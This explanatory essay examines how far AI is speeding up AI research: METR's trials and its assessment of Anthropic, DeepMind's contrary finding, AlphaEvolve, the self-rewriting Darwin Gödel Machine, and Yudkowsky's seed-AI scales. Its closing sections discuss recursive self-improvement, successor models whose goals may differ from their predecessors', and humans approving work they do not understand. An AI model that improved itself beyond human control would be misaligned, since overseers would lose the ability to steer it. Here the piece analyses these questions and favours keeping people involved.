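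The best-known measurement of AI's effect on individual work is a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes the setup. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had contributed to for years. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Most of the programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

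Tasks took the programmers 19 percent longer with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent. They had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

Those models are long out of date. In a follow-up, METR (2026) found some evidence that AI was speeding programmers up, and thought they had probably gained more from it in early 2026 than a year before. But it called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. Kwa adds that programmers now so strongly preferred working with AI that METR could no longer measure the gain with a randomized trial. If the people who gain most from AI refuse to work without it, a trial of everyone else will underestimate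 the effect.

The 2025 result is still a reason to be cautious about surveys, because the programmers were wrong even about whether AI had helped them. But they were fairly new to the tools, so people who use agents every day may judge the effect more accurately.

### Eight times the code

Merged code per engineer at Anthropic rose eightfold, and in March 2026 its median employee estimated a fourfold gain in output, but the company did not claim a similar gain in the pace of research. Kwa quotes the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic described the model's abilities and risks in April. Anthropic put the effect of AI "well short of" a sustained doubling of overall progress, with the gains mainly in engineering rather than research judgement. It did not publish how it made that estimate.

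Kwa estimated how writing eight times as much code would affect research. He assumed that researchers had spent about half their time coding before AI, and that AI did not help with the other half. Under these assumptions, a standard economic formula gives an increase in useful work by a factor of 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8. By Greenblatt's formula, progress would then be about 1.8 times as fast.

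| Quantity | Gain |
|---|---|
| Merged code per engineer | 8 times |
| Useful work per researcher | About 2.8 times |
| Pace of AI progress | About 1.8 times |

The middle figure depends little on whether code can replace other kinds of research work. If it mostly can't, researchers will move their time away from coding, so they could produce eight times the code only if coding had become about 23 times faster, which would leave them much more time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time on it, and a fivefold gain in coding speed is enough to produce that much code. Kwa's estimate is 2.75 in one case and 2.91 in the other.

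A bigger problem is that a line of code may do less useful work in 2026 than it did in 2024. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI code is 1.83 times as long for the same job, Anthropic's increase, adjusted for length, is about 4.4 times, and the gain in useful work falls to about 2.1 times. Some of the code also does things that nobody would have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming all the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check.

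However, AI probably also helps with work other than coding. If it makes that work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's final estimate, which counted only the help from coding agents, was about 2.5. He noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

### What staff say about themselves

Survey estimates vary more, partly because the questions differ. METR (2026) asked people separately how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer for speed was 3 times, while the medians for value were between 1.4 and 2 times. Respondents apparently recognised that some of the extra tasks they finished had little value.

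Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if staff worked four times as fast, AI progress would speed up by a factor of about 1.75. Greenblatt's formula gives about 2.1 for the same gain. Redwood Research doubted the fourfold figure and guessed that the true productivity gain was about 1.55 times. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

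By October, Anthropic's staff estimated that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate from a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They responded to informal polls by clicking on emoji. If their estimates were right, Greenblatt's formula would put the pace of progress at almost four times its old level, with no increase in computing power. Measurements of the models themselves do not show a speedup close to that size.

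### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

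METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the assessors did not all agree.

Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had previously reported 1.7 times. Infobae explains that METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released.

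In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the same rate as before. Including the newer internal models makes a lasting change in that rate more likely.

The figure of 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Brinsa notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how hard the test questions were, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to such tests than its competitors' models.

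METR's overall judgement also relied on evidence it could not publish. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

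Outsiders therefore have to trust METR for much of the case, and they have some reason to. METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, so it was not just confirming what it already believed, and McCandlish said that many of its conclusions matched his own. But METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions might reduce that access. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

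### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company can speed up for reasons other than AI assistance. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on several measures around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. People developed the method for training these models to work through a problem at length before answering.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. Hiring is harder to rule out. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR hiring was probably the largest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they now tried far more ideas.

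METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of it by October 2026. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would have moved at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then have made Anthropic's progress 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast.

This is close to the 1.8 that Kwa's method gives, but the agreement may be partly luck. Kwa used figures from the spring, before Anthropic had finished training its latest internal models. Both estimates could also easily be wrong by more than the difference between them.

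KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that AI was still mainly assisting people, but that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon make highly significant contributions to training by itself. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this, and its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

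### Google DeepMind's contrary finding

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. DeepMind's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

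Both findings could be correct. The companies used different indexes, and each index measures only the abilities it tests. The results also depend on the comparison period. METR noted that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, its later progress would look like a greater acceleration, while a company that had improved steadily throughout would show none.

The companies may also differ in how they make progress. If Google DeepMind relies more on added computing power, faster researchers would make less difference to its results. Anthropic may have gained more from new staff, or it may have given staff stronger internal models and changed more of its work around those models. The evidence also comes from different sources, since METR, an outside group, spent weeks with Anthropic's data and researchers, while Google DeepMind assessed itself for the October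 finding.

A steady rate of progress also doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing. The growth equation implies that even steady progress takes more and more research effort, and AI could be supplying some of it. To measure AI's contribution, Google DeepMind would have to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, which a steady line on a graph can't show.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression a month later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The remark is compatible with a steady index if progress would have slowed without a major contribution from AI. More frequent releases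 also needn't mean faster progress, since a company can divide the same improvement among more models. But Kavukcuoglu may have been more enthusiastic than the October data justified, or have had newer results in mind.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Redwood Research describes as a doubling. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

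A private version of the report was less definite. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

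METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But it said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and KSL quotes its view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, according to thezvi.

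On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. The policy applies if the company either observes or expects such a speed-up. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It therefore did not say that AI had already doubled the pace of its research. That is consistent with the estimate of 1.7 derived from METR's figures, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be above or below two.

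The threshold also leaves out growth in computing power. Kwa gives an example in which computing power grows eightfold over two years while AI makes researchers 3.5 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, AI assistance alone would only just double the pace of progress, but with the added computing power, progress would be about five times as fast.

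## Where present AI falls on the 2002 scales

AI has already improved some of the systems used to run or train it. How far this counts as self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense depends on what the AI changed, what stayed fixed and who decided what was an improvement.

### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve programs. A person gives it instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each attempt (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). The starting program should already work, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*. AlphaEvolve then repeatedly picks programs from its database, has the language models suggest changes, scores the results and adds the best ones to the database.

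Google's engineers used AlphaEvolve on a kernel, a small specialised program, that multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. AlphaEvolve changed the rule for dividing large matrices into blocks but didn't change the multiplication, and the engineers chose running time on real chips as the measure. The kernel became 23 percent faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5 percent of the training time. The work took days instead of the usual months.

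AlphaEvolve also wrote a short new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing power, and Google preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it. AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit for Google's AI chips (TPUs), though other design software independently made the same saving.

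AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so Gemini helped speed up its own training. The effect was small. Training time fell by 1 percent, and it would take 69 successive cuts of that size to halve it. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and wrote that each round of feedback took months. As a next step, they suggested training new models to match what the current ones achieve with AlphaEvolve's help.

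A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company regularly used the system to design its next generation of TPUs, and had built one of the system's circuits into them. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for managing fast memory, a job that used to take people months. The company did not say how much faster these changes made the new chips.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

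The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", an AI that would change itself only after proving the change beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests. It started with a simple coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The agent read the records of its own test attempts, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The researchers' software then tested the new version and kept it in an archive if it could still edit code. Any agent in the archive could be chosen to produce further versions, but high scorers with few descendants were the most likely to be chosen.

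After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a test in which an AI must fix real bugs in open-source software. The first agent had solved 20 percent. The agents had learned to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts and pick the best.

The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the procedure for choosing which agents to develop stayed the same throughout. People also chose the tests, which were SWE-bench and Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. A follow-up, *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), used the same two tests.

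Picking the best of 80 agents exaggerates the gain somewhat, but most of it seems real. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19 percent and the evolved one 59.5 percent. On Polyglot, which that run had not used, the original agent scored 14.2 percent and the evolved one 28.9 percent.

In a control experiment, the original agent made all the changes to later versions. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the agents in the main experiment kept progressing because they had become better at modifying agents. The researchers did not know whether a run longer than two weeks would have brought further gains.

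### Anthropic's speed test

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task of making a small AI model's training program run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the program, times it and tries again. Anthropic sets the goal, the measure and the checks that the program still works correctly.

Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast, though they might do much better with more time.

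Anthropic warns that these figures are not speedups of real training, because the result depends on how inefficient the original program was. The comparison between models is more informative, but Claude did not change itself in this test. The improvement from 3 to 52 came from new models that people and AI had developed together.

### Placing present AI on the scales

A language model cannot usefully rewrite its own weights, so the closest it can come to changing itself is changing the software around it or helping to train its successor, and the table includes both.

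| Scale | Best fit in late 2026 | Closest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of code | Stage 3: can invent algorithms | Stage 4: can invent new processes of thought |
| Self-improvement | Stage 3: many possible improvements, but only people open up new kinds | Stage 4: the AI's own improvements sometimes do so too |
| Source of improvement | Stage 3: AI does significant work, people supply the creativity | Stage 4: both do the same kind of work, people ahead |
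| Overall intelligence | Infrahuman, but far above people in some abilities | Human-equivalent, which the scale leaves out |

On the first scale, present AI is well past the level of an optimizing compiler. AlphaEvolve took code that a compiler had already optimized and made its main part 32 percent faster. Current models can also easily swap an array for a linked list, though they could have learned that from a textbook.

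They could not have learned AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers that way. It needs 48 multiplications. The standard method needs 49, and nobody had improved on that in 56 years. AlphaEvolve works by trial and error, but a language model suggests its changes, so they are not the blind changes that Yudkowsky considered unintelligent. The system did worse when Novikov and colleagues used only a small model. The third stage also requires an AI to connect a measure of its own thinking with the algorithm responsible. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did this when they read their test records and rewrote their editing tools.

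To reach the fourth stage, an AI has to connect a concept of intelligence with its own thinking, and from there with its source code and stored data. Models can discuss theories of intelligence and propose new training methods. The stage doesn't require good methods, so even the weak ones from Epoch AI's test might count if they were new. However, most of a model's stored data is in its weights, which remain largely unreadable, so the third stage is a better fit.

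The self-improvement scale is harder to apply. A single run of AlphaEvolve resembles the second stage, search, because the starting program and the evaluator limit the kinds of improvement it can find. A whole laboratory is closer to the third stage. Anthropic reports that its staff, working with Claude, now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue, so they still have visible improvements left to make when the next model arrives.

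The Darwin Gödel Machine's control experiment is the best evidence for the fourth stage. With the same language model, agents that had changed themselves kept finding improvements after the fixed agent had nearly stopped. But they mostly came up with the sort of tools people had already built for other agents, and their SWE-bench score only matched that of the best open-source agent designed by people. It is debatable whether this opened up a new kind of improvement. Something similar may be happening more slowly as AI helps to train models that are better at AI research. As long as people supply most of the main ideas for those models, the third stage fits better, but the case for the fourth is strong because it requires such breakthroughs only "sometimes".

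The third scale concerns how much the programmers contribute. At the second stage, the AI's work does not significantly speed up the project. Google DeepMind's steady rate of progress is compatible with this stage, but METR's findings at Anthropic are not. At the third stage, the AI does much of the work and people supply nearly all the creativity, which matches what OpenAI's researchers said about GPT-6 Astra. They said an agent supplied some key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is a reason to consider the fourth stage. The success of Anthropic's agents on weak-to-strong supervision is another reason, although people chose that problem and how to score it.

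AI's share of the work also varies with the task. On tasks like the speed test, AI now does better than a skilled person can in a day, which would put it beyond the last stage Yudkowsky listed. People still do most of the work of choosing what to research, and they usually do it better than AI.

Current models pass Yudkowsky's test for infrahuman AI, since many people who talk to them recognise a mind at the other end. They fit the rest of the definition less well, because a model that proves a conjecture mathematicians had worked on for decades is not substantially weaker than a person in any ordinary sense. The prehuman stage is defined as intelligence that is not a significant part of human intelligence, and that description is no longer believable for systems that can do a programmer's work. Someone could still argue for that stage because models learn so differently from people and,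 without added software, retain nothing new from one conversation to the next.

Yudkowsky's looser term "near-human" fits present AI better. Models have been better than people in some abilities and worse in others since at least mid-2025, when they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad but scored zero for long-term memory. This near-human stage has already lasted far longer than he expected it to in a hard takeoff.

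### How the predicted sequence fared

AI did become useful to programmers before it could do much AI research. As predicted in the 2000 plan, it worked inside the programmer's editor, helped find bugs, and earned money that paid for further development. It also succeeded first on problems with clear measures of success. AlphaEvolve needs an automatic evaluator, and agents that do well when they have one have produced poor papers on open questions. Yudkowsky had expected any young AI to do better on problems with clear measures, and training language models on tasks that a computer can check strengthens this tendency.

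Present AI is also better at programming than at tasks in general, though it lacks the built-in sense for code that was expected to give it that lead. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 scored 70 percent on a coding test, CursorBench, but completed only 26.2 percent of the tasks on AutomationBench, which tests how well agents automate work on a computer. The two tests may not be equally hard, so the gap is weak evidence by itself. The poor performance of robots at household tasks is stronger evidence.

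In the plan, people would tell an AI in ordinary language what program they wanted only near the end, after the self-optimizing compiler, but they began doing this early on, with chatbots, because language models learned English and programming languages from the same text.

Yudkowsky hoped for a full seed AI by 2005 or 2010, but even useful coding assistants took about two decades to arrive. He also estimated that AI would arrive in 2020 if progress continued at its existing rate. That date was much closer to when capable language models appeared, but they were not the self-rewriting AI he meant.

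Yudkowsky was also wrong about how people would build AI. Language models got their abilities from training, and nobody designed the parts of their minds and fitted them together. By late 2000 he thought a small private team might be enough, but several large companies built the leading systems, with enormous numbers of chips and income from customers. The plan he had abandoned, in which a whole industry paid for the work, was closer in this respect, although he wanted the core of the AI to be open-source.

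The self-rewriting program exists only in part. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own source code, but that code is a thin layer around a model it cannot change. Zhang and colleagues suggested that later versions might rewrite their own training programs and so update the model too. They left this out because it would have needed much more computing power and complicated the experiment.

### Whether a model and its laboratory form a seed AI

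A language model by itself is not a seed AI in Yudkowsky's sense. Its developers designed it to predict text and then to be useful, not to understand and improve itself. It understands little about how it works, and it cannot retrain itself without chips and software that other people control.

The model and its laboratory together come closer to a seed AI than the model alone. Human involvement does not rule this out, since programmers do most of the work in all the early stages of a seed AI. Yudkowsky also said that development under this approach can "coopt any degree of intelligence, however small" that the system shows. AI companies now do this when they use each model to help build the next.

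However, this definition may be too broad. Chip makers have long designed new processors with software that runs on older ones, and few people would call a chip company a seed AI. A language model differs from a processor because it can suggest and test improvements to its successor, whereas a processor only runs the design software faster.

Yudkowsky imagined one mind that would persist as it changed, whereas a laboratory trains a new network and retires the old one, which raises the question of whether the successor is the same AI. The answer doesn't affect the growth equation, which depends only on how good the software is. It matters more for safety, because the months of training between models give people time to test each one, and because a new network may not have the same goals as the old one.

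Weston and Foerster, two researchers at Meta, set a stricter standard for recursive self-improvement in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025). They list five things an AI could learn to improve in itself: its weights, training data, objective, architecture and overall code. Ordinary training changes only the weights. They put AlphaEvolve in a category of systems that change everything but the data, and reserve "recursive self-improvement" for a system that changes all five and designs ever more capable versions of itself. In December 2025, they considered such a system still theoretical.

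By late 2026, AI had helped with most of the five in one laboratory or another, but people still decided which changes to use in a new model. A leading laboratory can therefore reasonably be called a seed AI in an early, programmer-dominated stage, if the term covers the people as well as the model. There is no good evidence that the rest of the laboratory would keep improving without the people.

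### Improving AI together

Weston and Foerster propose "co-improvement", in which people and AI do AI research together and each makes the other better at it. They argue that autonomous self-improvement is neither the fastest nor the safest way to build AI more capable than people. Their proposal would make the mixed stage of the 2002 scale, where both contribute, a goal. Yudkowsky had treated it as a stage on the way to AI that could continue improving without people.

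They argue that people and AI would make faster progress together because their strengths differ. Past breakthroughs took researchers great effort and many dead ends, so they expect a better research partner to help find the next one sooner. They also argue that collaboration is safer, because people who take part in every step can steer the work, whereas an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal. They want developers to create tests of how well an AI collaborates on research, from choosing problems to analysing errors, and then train models to do better on them, as developers have already done for coding.

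For now, the experiments of 2026 support the argument that research goes faster with people involved. Agents were good at engineering and poor at judging their own results, and Anthropic's nine agents made faster progress when people gave each of them a different direction. But Weston and Foerster also expect AI to surpass people at every task by a large margin. If it does, people will eventually slow the research down, as they already do at Anthropic when they review code. Safety would then be the only argument for keeping people involved, and a company that did so could fall behind one that did not.

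People can also take part in every step without being in control. A researcher who approves an experiment without understanding it provides little protection. Weston and Foerster propose that people learn from the collaboration too, so that their understanding grows with the AI's ability. This might work for a while, but people cannot add computing power to their brains or copy what a colleague has learned.

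Weston and Foerster accept that successful co-improvement would probably end in a system able to improve itself. They hope people would have had more chances to guide it by then, and they want people to remain a necessary part of all decisions afterwards. Anthropic thinks AI will probably come to do most of the work of AI development, while people set directions and judge results. It also thinks AI could plausibly later design its own successors, with people mostly checking and overseeing the work.
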